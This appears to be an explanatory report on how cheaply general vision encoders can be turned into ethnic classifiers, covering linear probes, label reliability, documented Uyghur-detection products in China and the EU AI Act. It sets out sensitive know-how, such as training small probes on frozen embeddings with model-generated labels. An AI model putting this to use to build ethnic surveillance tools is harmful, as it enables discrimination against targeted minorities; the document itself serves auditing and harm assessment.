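# Can general vision models be cheaply repurposed for ethnic classification? Probes, attribute removal and release audits

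## What it means to repurpose a vision model, and what ethnic labels measure

A general vision model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. It is trained on a broad collection of images, sometimes with accompanying text. Developers publish encoders so that other people can build on them, and the same encoder may end up in a plant-identification app, a tool for reading eye scans and a system for ethnic classification, which automatically sorts people by race or ethnicity. Specialised products for ethnic classification already exist, but someone with a general encoder may not need one. They can attach a small classifier to the encoder and train only that classifier on labelled photographs of faces. How much does this cost in practice, and can a developer prevent it, or at least measure the risk before publishing the model?

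Whether a general vision model can be repurposed for ethnic classification depends partly on engineering and partly on the labels, because every accuracy figure for this task is the rate at which the model's output matches labels that somebody assigned, usually by looking at the photograph.

### From a downloaded encoder to a classifier

An embedding is the list of numbers, typically several hundred, that an encoder produces for one image. No single number has an obvious meaning, but together they summarise the image well enough that a very simple program can often use them to identify a property that nobody trained the encoder to output.

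To check for such a property, researchers usually freeze the encoder, keeping its weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged, and train a simple classifier on the embeddings. In *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of general models on retinal images, a frozen encoder $f_\theta$ maps each image $x_i$ to an embedding $z_i = f_\theta(x_i)$. A logistic regression then computes $\ell_i = w^\top z_i + b$, a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. With an embedding of 768 numbers, that makes 769 adjustable values for a yes-or-no question, or 5,383 for a choice among seven categories, compared with millions in the encoder.

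This set-up is a linear probe. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can use patterns that a weighted sum misses. *FOCUS* uses the same probe configuration for every model to keep the comparison fair, and warns that other settings could shift the absolute scores. That warning matters more for a safety test than for a leaderboard. A successful probe proves that the information is present and easy to reach, but if a probe fails, a different one might still succeed.

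Fine-tuning continues training the encoder itself, changing some or all of its weights. Zero-shot classification requires no further training. It uses a model trained on images together with text, which represents both as embeddings in the same space. The user writes out the category names, and the program picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

Put in order of effort, these options form a ladder.

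| Rung | What the person does | Labelled faces needed | Change to the released weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Writes category names or a question | None | None |
| Linear probe | Trains a weighted sum on frozen embeddings | Some | None |
| Nonlinear probe | Trains a small network on frozen embeddings | Some, usually more | None |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training the encoder | More again | Some or all |
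| Training from scratch | Trains a new network on faces alone | Most | The released model plays no part |

The second and third steps take little work. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained shallow classifiers on the frozen embeddings of general models to sort faces into four ethnicity classes, with no person appearing in both the training and test photographs. The best combination of model and classifier reached 95.84%.

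The clearest case of fine-tuning comes from a bias audit. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examines who appears in a web-scraped collection of 400 million captioned images that developers use to train other models. The team fine-tuned SigLIP, a general image-text model, to assign seven perceived race or ethnicity categories plus "unclear", and then ran it over 199,931,986 detected people. Labels are normally the expensive part, but here three multimodal models supplied them, and the team kept only the images on which all three agreed. The team releases the labels and the classifier only on request, acknowledging that an audit tool of this kind is also an ethnic classifier.

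A developer who wants to prevent misuse therefore has to say which rung a safeguard is meant to block. A safeguard that defeats a linear probe may do nothing against fine-tuning. Since the top rung is always open to anyone with enough labelled faces, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much easier the released model makes the task than the best alternative already available.

### Reading the scores

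Accuracy is the share of faces to which a classifier gives the same label as the dataset does. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. On a test set of 700 faces, 100 from each of seven groups, a classifier that gives every face the same label gets 100 right, or 14.3%, and random answers do about as well. A score of 50% on that test would be poor for a product, but it is three and a half times chance, so the embeddings contain information about the labels.

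Real image collections are seldom evenly split between ethnic groups. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), workers labelled people in web photographs and classed 62.5% of them as White. A program that always answers "White" would be 62.5% accurate on that collection without any ability to tell the groups apart. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing accuracy within each group and averaging the results with equal weight. The same program scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other seven, so its balanced accuracy is 12.5%.

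The gap between the two measures can be large for serious classifiers too. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, trained a classifier on their own dataset of 108,501 faces in seven race groups, then tested it on photographs from tweets, news media and protest coverage. Averaged over the three sources, plain accuracy was 81.5%. By group it was 92.8% for White faces and 81.5% for Black faces, but 37.6% for Southeast Asian and 24.7% for Latino faces. The equal-weight average of the seven group figures is 64.0%. (Confusingly, the FairFace paper uses "balanced accuracy" for a different idea, accuracy that is the same across groups.)

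Many studies report a third number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which suits yes-or-no questions such as whether a face belongs to a particular group. The classifier scores each face, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gets 0.5 however rare the group is, and a perfect classifier gets 1. This makes AUROC useful for comparing encoders but a poor guide to how a classifier performs in use. For example, a classifier that flags 90% of a group's members and 10% of everyone else can have an AUROC above 0.95. If the group makes up 1% of a crowd of 1,000, that classifier flags 9 members and 99 other people.

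### How annotators make the labels

FairFace is a common benchmark for ethnic classification. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with the categories of the US Census. They dropped Hawaiian and Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few examples, and made separate categories for Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces because these groups "look clearly distinct". They counted Latino as a race because they held that an observer can judge it from facial appearance, though the 24.7% above is hard to reconcile with that. They rejected skin colour as a substitute because their measurements showed that it could not distinguish many of the groups, such as East Asian and White.

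The photographs came mostly from Flickr. To stop White faces from dominating, Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled an initial random sample of 7,125 faces, used it to estimate each country's demographic make-up, and adjusted how many pictures they drew from each country. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged every face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, the researchers sent the photograph to three new workers and discarded it if those workers did not agree either. Finally, the researchers trained a model on these labels, ran it on the dataset, and manually checked the faces where its prediction differed from the label.

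Each step is sensible. Together they produce labels of perceived ethnicity, which annotators assign from photographs of faces clear enough for most annotators to agree. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, uses FairFace as an example of labels that capture race as the annotator perceives it. It also criticizes dataset documentation for rarely explaining how the creators chose their categories, which gives a false impression of objectivity.

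Garcia and colleagues reported how often annotators agreed on the uncleaned labels in PHASE, their set of annotations on web photographs. Three workers labelled each person, choosing among FairFace's seven groups, "Other" and "unsure", and saw only the cropped person. All three chose the same ethnicity for 50.9% of the people, and at least two did for 90.1%. All three agreed on gender for 92.5%.

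The usual summary of such figures is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate at which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if they answered at random in the same overall proportions. In PHASE, kappa was 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.89 for gender. The published shares imply that two workers picked at random agreed on the ethnicity of about 64% of people. Because so many labels were "White", they would have agreed on roughly 39% by chance, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.39)/(1 − 0.39) = 0.41. The PHASE paper rates this agreement as moderate and suggests that it may still overstate how reliable the labels are, since 73.8% of the workers were American and may have shared a way of seeing race.

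### Why disagreement limits measurable accuracy

When annotators disagree about a face, no classifier can match all of their labels, so disagreement limits accuracy. Suppose a fraction $p_c(x)$ of annotators would give face $x$ the label $c$. If the test label comes from one annotator, the best classifier picks each face's most popular label, and its expected accuracy is the average over faces of $\max_c p_c(x)$. If annotators split two to one on a face, the highest expected accuracy on that face is 67%.

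PHASE allows a rough estimate of the ceiling. Someone who knew the most common of the three answers for every person would match a randomly chosen worker on all of the 50.9% where the three agreed, two thirds of the 39.2% where two agreed, and one third of the rest, where all three differed, or about 80% overall. The true ceiling is probably somewhat lower, because the worker being matched also helped to determine the most common answer.

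Yet classifiers in the literature score above 90%, because most datasets remove disagreement before anyone measures accuracy. FairFace uses majority votes and drops faces on which annotators can't agree. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) went further. It had a single annotator sort faces into Asian, Black, Indian and White, and deleted a whole image if any face in it was uncertain or outside the four groups. It then found that a simple classifier could recover most of the labels from face embeddings, and took this as a sign of coherent annotation. The result does suggest coherence, but coherence is easier to reach with one annotator and no hard faces.

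Girrbach and colleagues give the most useful comparison because they tested one classifier against both model labels and human labels. Their fine-tuned SigLIP scored 87.4% on held-out images that three models had labelled unanimously. On 648 further images labelled by two people, the average kappa between classifier and human was 0.638, almost as high as the 0.654 between the two humans. Human agreement is not an upper limit, since a program that always picked the most popular label for each image could agree with individual annotators more often than they agree with each other. A low score on perceived ethnicity can thus reflect a weak encoder or labels that people disagree about, and distinguishing the two requires measuring human agreement on the same images.

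### Where the categories overlap

Girrbach and colleagues found the most disagreement among White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and between East and Southeast Asian ones. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), an audit of image generators, 19 people each judged 300 computer-generated faces, 50 for each of six categories. They identified 96% of Asian, 97% of Black and 89% of White faces correctly. They labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and divided Latino faces almost equally between Latino and Middle Eastern.

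The team also measured separation in the embedding space of the FairFace classifier, dividing the distance between two groups' centres by the typical spread within them. White, Black and Asian faces were 5.96 to 7.02 apart. For Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces the values were 0.11 to 0.48, so these groups almost entirely overlapped. Both results need some discounting. The "correct" race of a synthetic face is only the one named in its prompt, so a generator that draws Latino faces badly would produce the same confusion. The embedding space belongs to a classifier already weak on Latino faces, so it is weak evidence of what a general encoder separates.

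However, a study with real people points the same way. Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026), in *What is socially constructed about race?*, showed 24 photographs to 80 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States. The table gives the share of students' answers that matched the race the people in the photographs had stated for themselves.

| Students in | Asian faces | Black faces | Latino faces | White faces |
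| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 87% | 55% | 33% | 96% |
| Sweden | 93% | 78% | 47% | 97% |
| United States | 92% | 81% | 52% | 93% |

Swedish students called Latino faces Middle Eastern 42.1% of the time. The researchers connect this with Sweden's sizeable Syrian and Iraqi minorities, because people assign faces to the groups they know. The sample is small, and offering "Middle Eastern" and "Mixed" as choices added mismatches, since nobody pictured had those labels. But the researchers had also left out faces that looked untypical of their group, so mismatches may well be more common in everyday life.

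Many researchers respond by merging categories. Wei and colleagues combined Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, reduced FairFace's seven classes to three for the same reason. Merging makes labels more reliable and raises scores, but it hides the groups that were merged. Accuracy on three or four classes is therefore not comparable with accuracy on seven.

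Datasets can be inconsistent with one another even when their category names match. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) fine-tuned the same general network separately on four face datasets that all use the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian. The classifier trained on one of them, BFW, scored 90.3% on its own dataset but averaged 72.2% on the other three. The one trained on FairFace dropped less, from 85.7% to 81.0%.

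To test whether a lack of data explained such drops, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. With one exception, classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different full datasets did. They conclude that the datasets encode conflicting rules for assigning race. They also gathered 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups and measured how far the four classifiers agreed. Kappa was 0.96 for Korean and 0.94 for Icelandic faces, but 0.58 for Ethiopian, 0.47 for Filipino and 0.35 for Balochi faces. Khan and Fu read this pattern as evidence that the categories partly encode stereotypes.

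### Perceived and self-reported ethnicity

A self-reported label records how a person describes themselves, which can differ sharply from how others classify them. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, a review, cites a US health survey in which observers' classifications matched self-reports for 98% of White and 96% of Black participants, but only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islanders. FairFace has no category for this last group.

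Image datasets with self-reported labels are rare. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) built one, FHIBE, from 10,318 photographs of 1,981 consenting people in 81 countries and areas, who reported their own ancestry. They describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, state that reviewers could not validate many of the self-reported attributes by looking at the image. The datasheet also prohibits training models on the data, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. A probe is a trained classifier, so a developer who trained one on FHIBE to test an encoder would have to fit within that exception.

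### Harm without sound categories

*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) argues that race is a fact about a person's social position rather than an inherent property, so racial statistics reflect no stable "ground truth". *Position* (Doh, Höltgen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the categories used in machine learning are centred on the United States and erase mixed-race people. A classifier for such categories could still work and do a lot of damage.

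Critics of the categories reject that conclusion. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) holds that race is socially constructed and "still has power". Khan and Fu cite the same work for the point that people are affected by the race others believe them to be. A guard can turn away everyone who looks foreign to him without checking their ancestry, and software that reproduces his judgement can apply it at every camera. Girrbach and colleagues used a classifier whose labels matched people's about as well as people's labels matched each other's, and it labelled some 200 million human figures.

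Mistakes also cause harm. Xiang and colleagues list entrenched stereotypes and psychological harm among the effects of guessing race from pictures. Khan and Fu examined people with many photographs each and found that the classifiers' disagreements were concentrated on particular individuals, so someone at the edge of a category can expect repeated mistakes.

Which labels a developer should use to test an encoder before release depends on the purpose of the test. Using self-reported ancestry respects the people in the pictures and is the better basis for studying how well a system serves them. But discrimination by camera works through appearance, so a perceived-ethnicity label, despite its faults, is closer to what a misuser would try to predict.

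## Ethnic classification in use, and the law on it

Chinese police forces are the best-documented buyers of ethnic classification. They most often want cameras to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people from Xinjiang in north-west China, where the authorities have detained them en masse since 2016. Much of the evidence comes from tenders, patents and company websites found by IPVM, an American research and trade publication on video surveillance. IPVM is openly hostile to the Chinese manufacturers it covers, so its commentary should be read with some caution. But it quotes the documents directly, and the companies have mostly deleted or disowned the passages rather than called them forgeries.

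### Standards and tenders

In December 2017 IPVM found a draft Ministry of Public Security standard for face recognition in surveillance systems that included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" in its list of functions. The ministry never published the draft, according to *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report by an IPVM director to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. A similar national standard published the same year lists "ethnicity" and "skin color" as attributes but names no group. These features are officially only "recommended", but Healy cites a supplier of the standards who advises readers to treat that word as "mandatory".

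Tenders are more explicit. IPVM found 12 government projects from January 2018 to October 2019 that required Uyghur analytics. They were in places across China, including Beijing, Gansu and Fujian, but none was in Xinjiang. Most buyers were police bodies, but one was a court in the southern city of Yulin, whose tender required software that could label faces as Uyghur or Han. A tender is good evidence of what a buyer wanted and was prepared to pay for, but it doesn't show that the winning bidder delivered the function or that it worked.

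The 2017 draft required only 70% accuracy, which would produce mostly false alarms where Uyghurs are a small minority. If 100 of 10,000 passers-by are Uyghur and the classifier identifies 70% of each group correctly, it will raise 70 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones. A police force that faces no penalty for stopping the wrong person may accept that many errors.

### Advertisements, software and tests

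Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, advertised a camera on its Chinese website that it said could analyse "ethnicity (such as Uyghurs, Han)" along with sex, skin colour, glasses, masks, hats and beards, all with at least 90% accuracy. Google indexed the page in April 2019. The excerpt that IPVM published cites no test for the accuracy figure, and it seems unlikely that the same figure applies to both hats and ethnicity. Hikvision deleted the page soon after IPVM asked about it that November, and declined to comment. The company had shown an "ethnic minority" detection feature at a conference in 2018, and the New York Times had reported that it began phasing out such features that year.

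The evidence on Dahua, the second-largest maker, comes from software and manuals. In November 2020 an engineer, Serge Bazanski, noticed a setting for Uyghurs in code that Dahua had posted publicly. Dahua removed the code and told the South China Morning Post that it did not sell products with ethnicity-focused recognition. Three months later the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021) described screenshots, supplied by IPVM, of support documents for a Dahua police platform. The documents referred to "real-time warning for Uighurs" and to a separate warning for "non-local Uighurs", and specified that the feature needed particular equipment. The newspaper could not establish whether anyone had deployed it. A manual is stronger evidence than an advertisement that a feature exists, because a company has little reason to explain to customers how to operate one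 that doesn't.

In 2022 IPVM found specifications for four Dahua cameras that listed race, skin colour and the facial attributes of people from the Xinjiang and Tibet regions. This time, according to Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs*, Dahua accepted that the wording was authentic, called it an "error" in the documentation and thanked IPVM for pointing it out.

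IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a Huawei test report dated 8 January 2018, which was marked confidential but hosted on Huawei's own website. Huawei had run face recognition software from Megvii, a Chinese AI company, on its own servers, cameras and cloud platform, and checked dozens of functions. The software "passed" the tests for "Uyghur alert" and for determining ethnicity. The published excerpts do not include an error rate, so passing may mean only that an alarm appeared when it should.

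Huawei replied that this was simply a test without real-world application and that it supplied only general-purpose products. Its French branch added that Huawei took no part in building the application layers that determine how customers use its technology. A publisher of a general vision model could make the same defence with more justification, because it would not normally have tested an ethnic alarm itself and marked it as passed.

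Ethnic classification has been built into software for moderating online pictures and videos as well as into camera systems. Healy found a guide to Alibaba's cloud service that listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the attributes its moderation software could return, so the software could flag a Uyghur face in an upload for review or removal. A similar guide from Kingsoft, another cloud provider, included a sample result with 48.7% confidence that the face was Uyghur.

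### Patents and the companies' replies

IPVM also searched patent filings and shared its findings with the BBC. The table combines Healy's account of the filings with the replies in BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*.

| Company | Filed | Categories in the filing | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences | July 2018 | Han, Uyghur | The reference should never have been there; Huawei would ask to delete it |
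| Megvii | June 2019 | Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, unknown | It would withdraw the application; it had never developed ethnic labelling and never would |
| SenseTime | July 2019 | Han, non-Han, unknown; or the same five as Megvii | The references were "regrettable" and predated its code of ethics |
| Alibaba | 2016 | Race, ethnicity or region, with no group named | It never intended to target ethnic groups and would not permit it |
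| Baidu | 2019 | Ethnicity, with no group named | The wording illustrated the technique, not an expected use |

Patents are weak evidence that a product exists, because applicants list every use they can think of to widen their claim. This makes Baidu's explanation plausible. Patents are better evidence of intent where the text describes a purpose. SenseTime's example was a search for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard, and Megvii's filing mentioned a direct connection to face recognition systems that the police had already built.

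The denials vary in credibility. Megvii's statement that it had not developed ethnic labelling is very hard to reconcile with the 2018 test that its software passed. Alibaba's denial seems somewhat inconsistent with its own cloud guide.

### Newer records

Hikvision announced in July 2022 that it had stopped equipping cameras with minority recognition. That December the government of Chengmai County, on the island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million surveillance contract. IPVM obtained the contract document, and The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported that it specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of the "Standard Configuration". Hikvision did not reply to IPVM. The contract went to another firm, which was to supply Hikvision equipment. It is the best single record that an authority was still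 buying the function after the announcement, but officials do copy old specification sheets into new contracts, and nobody has reported on what was installed.

Two reports from C4ADS, a research group in Washington, extend the record to 2026. In *Hardwired Repression* (May 2026), Kondi identified the projects involving data centres among about 420,000 approved in Xinjiang. Kondi writes that the region's surveillance system reacts to signs of ethnic identity, such as whether a person "looks Uyghur". This finding is old, since its sources are a 2019 Human Rights Watch report and the Xinjiang Police Files, a leaked cache that dates back to 2018.

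The new material in *Hardwired Repression* is about hardware. In October 2024, a vocational school in Yanqi contracted for a system with 15 Hikvision face recognition terminals, each holding up to 50,000 faces. It logs students' meals and movements and sends an alert with a photograph when someone breaks curfew. Because the system recognises enrolled individuals, it doesn't need to infer their ethnicity from their faces. This may be one reason ethnic classifiers turn up so often in tenders from outside Xinjiang, where police are looking for strangers.

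The second report, *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), came out in September and covers Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi concludes that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and are acquiring AI-enabled biometrics. According to Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, the C4ADS team searched procurement records for 165 Chinese terms and flagged any record that contained at least two. In Xinjiang this produced 368 contracts, 55 of which listed a police bureau as the buyer.

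According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), the 346,298 records came from searches for official phrases such as "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm", so the security apparatus uses this phrase. Finding out how many contracts contain it, and whether any supplier delivered such an alarm recently, would require a count of that phrase alone. C4ADS warns that the authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts, so a shortage of recent examples is poor evidence that the practice has stopped.

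### Classifiers from research laboratories

Academic papers give accuracy figures, and some are very high. *DeepEthnic* (2019), a paper on sorting faces by ethnic group, lists a 2017 classifier that separated Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese faces with about 99% accuracy.

*Do They All Look the Same?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed a harder problem, telling Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces apart, with more modest results. The best of its networks, trained on photographs labelled by nationality, reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 38.9% for human raters. The network may have found facial differences that people miss, or it may have learned how people in each country style and photograph themselves. The paper's analysis lends some support to the second explanation, because the traits that differed most between the groups included fringes and smiling as well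 as bushy eyebrows. A classifier that relies on hairstyles will become less accurate when fashions change or when people move to another country and adopt its styles.

Clean photographs can raise a score considerably. Faces in research collections are often frontal, evenly lit and sharp, while street cameras record them from above, in motion and half in shadow. A subtler problem arises when each group's photographs come from a different source. If all the Uyghur portraits were taken at one university against a grey wall, and all the Han portraits at another against a white one, a network could score almost 100% by recognising the wall. Testing it on held-back portraits from the same two collections would not reveal the mistake, because the walls would be the same. Cropping tightly around the face removes the wall but leaves differences in camera, lighting and image compression.

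The remedy is to test on photographs from other sources. Accuracy fell when Khan and Fu did this, even though their datasets were far more varied than a set of studio portraits. An accuracy of 99% therefore shows that a network can separate two or three collections of pictures, but not that it would do as well on others. The police draft's minimum of 70% is probably a better guide to the accuracy its drafters expected on the street.

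### Where general models come in

The Chinese records date mostly from 2017 to 2020. CLIP, the OpenAI model that made general image-text encoders popular, came out in January 2021, so products documented before then cannot have depended on it or its successors. Their makers may well have started from networks pretrained on everyday pictures, which was already common practice. The published accounts describe functions, equipment and chips, but not the network that does the classifying. They show that there is demand for ethnic classification and that suppliers intended to meet it, but not that any of these buyers needed a general model to get it.

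Reuse of general models is openly documented elsewhere. Someone has fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14, the larger of the widely used CLIP versions, on the FairFace photographs and posted the result for download. The model card, a short description published with the model, reports 73.2% accuracy for race, about five times what guessing would score if the seven groups were equally common. That result is self-reported on one dataset, and a download page is not evidence that an authority uses the model. But anyone who wants a FairFace-style classifier can now get one without doing any training. The other clear case is SigLIP, which Girrbach and colleagues fine-tuned to audit a dataset.

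How much a general model helps depends on which parts of the work used to be expensive. In 2021, Healy described ethnicity detection as a significant investment, developed separately from face recognition, that needed thousands of hand-picked Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of labour. Consistent with this, Hikvision advertised for people to label images and video at an armed police camp in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and required applicants to be Han. Hikvision deleted the postings when IPVM asked about them and said the jobs were meant to serve commercial clients. Healy concedes that it is unclear which projects the jobs were for.

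Part of Healy's estimate is out of date. The probing results above suggest that training is now the cheap part. Labels are also cheaper, at least for categories that multimodal models can already recognise, as Girrbach's team showed. A narrow distinction such as Uyghur versus Han may still need human labelling.

A general encoder would probably be of little help to Hikvision or Megvii, which had engineers, face data and police contracts years before these models existed. It would be more useful to a small security firm, a landlord or a local official with a few hundred labelled photographs and no research department. These users would leave little of the evidence that IPVM and C4ADS collect, because they issue no tenders and file no patents.

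### The law on use

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using systems that categorise people individually from biometric data to deduce or infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

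Several limits narrow the ban.

- The system must sort people one by one. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, issued in February 2025, treat categorising a whole group without singling anyone out as outside the ban.
- The Act's definition of biometric categorisation leaves out features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a shop's filter for trying on products virtually.
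- Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets remains legal. The guidelines give the example of checking that a dataset represents all demographic groups fairly, which would cover much of the auditing work on web images.
- The text also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

The last exemption matters most here because, read broadly, it would let European police do what the Chinese tenders specified. The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading, since its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour, which police might do when searching a collection of photographs. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. The article names race but not ethnic origin, whereas the EU's data protection regulation names both, so a defendant could argue that Han and Uyghur are not races.

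For makers of general models, the ban's wording on purpose matters most. A developer who publishes an encoder for general use has not put an ethnic classifier on the market, and the ban applies to whoever adds the classifier and then sells or uses it. Duties to test a model before release are separate. The Act covers systems placed on the market or used in the EU, or whose output is used there, so it does not cover a county camera network in Hainan.

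China's national standards, by contrast, recommend recognising ethnicity, and IPVM notes that the kind of alarm software Huawei tested "is legal inside of the PRC". The Foreign Ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander" and denied that the use of face recognition in public places targets any ethnic group. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) describes a newer law that may increase demand for ethnicity recognition. The law, in force since the summer of 2026, promotes a single national identity among China's 56 recognised ethnic groups. The paper focuses on the policing of language and online content. The AI models Lopez tested were weaker at this than many assume, since they would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. But Article 52 of the law also requires local governments to complete alert systems for "major matters in the ethnicity sector", which is vague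 enough to justify buying many kinds of monitoring.

The United States has acted mainly through trade restrictions. In October 2019 it put Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and others on a list of foreign companies that may not freely buy American products, citing repression in Xinjiang. The Chengmai equipment still ran on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia said that it had no control over "downstream sale of its products". The listing also did not stop Americans from buying the companies' cameras. A separate law has barred the use of federal money for Dahua equipment since August 2020, but two months later a Californian school district spent $362,000 of federal funds on 57 Dahua camera kits for its buses. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the district had not known about the restrictions.

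## Linear probes on general image encoders

A public CLIP fine-tune, made by retraining a large encoder, reaches 73.2% on FairFace's seven race groups. A linear probe does about as well on the same groups without changing the encoder. Probing is therefore an informative test that takes little compute for developers deciding whether to publish an encoder, although the scores are easy to misread.

### How a probe works

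The test needs a collection of labelled face photographs. A researcher splits the collection into training and test sets by person rather than by photograph, runs every photograph through the frozen encoder once, and saves the embeddings. The probe uses only these embeddings, so the encoder isn't needed again.

When there are several categories, the usual probe is multinomial logistic regression. For each category $c$ it has a list of weights $w_c$, as long as the embedding, and a constant $b_c$. Given an embedding $z$, it computes one score per category and turns the $K$ scores into probabilities:

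$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)}$$

If three categories score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the probe's answer is the category that scored 2. Training looks for the weights that make the correct labels $y_i$ of the $n$ training faces as probable as possible:

$$\min_{W,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid z_i) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

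The last term penalises large weights, which tend to fit the quirks of particular photographs. Training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, so two people who use the same embeddings and the same $\lambda$ get probes that give the same answers.

For a 768-number embedding and seven categories, the probe has only 5,383 adjustable values, so it has little room to memorise and can learn from a modest number of examples. It also needs very little computing. The embeddings of FairFace's 86,744 training faces fill about 266 megabytes at four bytes per number, and one pass through them takes some 470 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The slow step is running the encoder over the photographs. The probe needs this only once, whereas fine-tuning repeats it on every pass.

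### White against everyone else

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and fitted a logistic regression on its embeddings to predict FairFace's labels. They compared this probe with FairFace's own classifier and with a probe on another encoder, trained to predict hashtags on Instagram pictures.

| Classifier | Correct on White faces | Correct on all other faces |
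| --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace's own model | 93.7% | 75.4% |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Linear probe on the Instagram encoder | 90.8% | 87.2% |

Radford and colleagues explain in a footnote that FairFace's model used only two classes for race, "White" and "Non-White", so the figures show how often each classifier chose correctly between those two. The 92.8% is therefore not accuracy across the six groups other than White. An East Asian face counts as correct if the answer is "Non-White", even if a seven-way probe would have called the same face Latino. Random guessing gets 50% in each column.

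A seven-way classifier's accuracy can't exceed the two-way accuracy of its own answers after the six non-White groups are merged, because every correct seven-way answer stays correct. But this limit could be far above the real seven-way accuracy, and the CLIP paper's results don't show by how much.

A linear probe with a few thousand trainable parameters on a general encoder beat a purpose-built network, by a wide margin on non-White faces. The Instagram encoder came close behind CLIP, so the information is not limited to models that learned from captions. Prompting CLIP without further training did much worse on White faces, at 58.3%, so the labelled examples mattered.

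### All seven groups

The seven-way figure comes from Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*. They were testing ways of removing gender and race from CLIP's embeddings, and first measured how well a logistic regression could predict each attribute. On FairFace, which has about 85,000 training and 10,000 validation images, the race probe scored 71% with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 74% with ViT-B/16. These versions divide the image into squares 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. Both produce embeddings of 512 numbers, so the probe had 3,591 adjustable values.

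Always answering "White", the largest group in FairFace, would score 19%. The race probe also scored 19% after the team applied fair PCA, a removal method, to the embeddings. For comparison, the same kind of probe scored 95% to 96% on gender and 60% to 62% on nine age bands. Always guessing the most common label would score 53% on gender and 30% on age.

A score of 74% does not seem low, since the public fine-tune started from a larger CLIP model and did no better. The gap of less than a point is not meaningful because the test set-ups may differ. Still, there is no sign that fine-tuning helped much. Much of the error probably comes from the labels, because annotators and classifiers both confuse Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian and White faces.

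Merging categories alone can raise accuracy by several points. Wei and colleagues tested FairFace's own classifier on 40,000 generated faces and found 78.9% accuracy with five race classes and 87.9% with four. On 739 real photographs, the same change raised accuracy from 86.6% to 90.0%.

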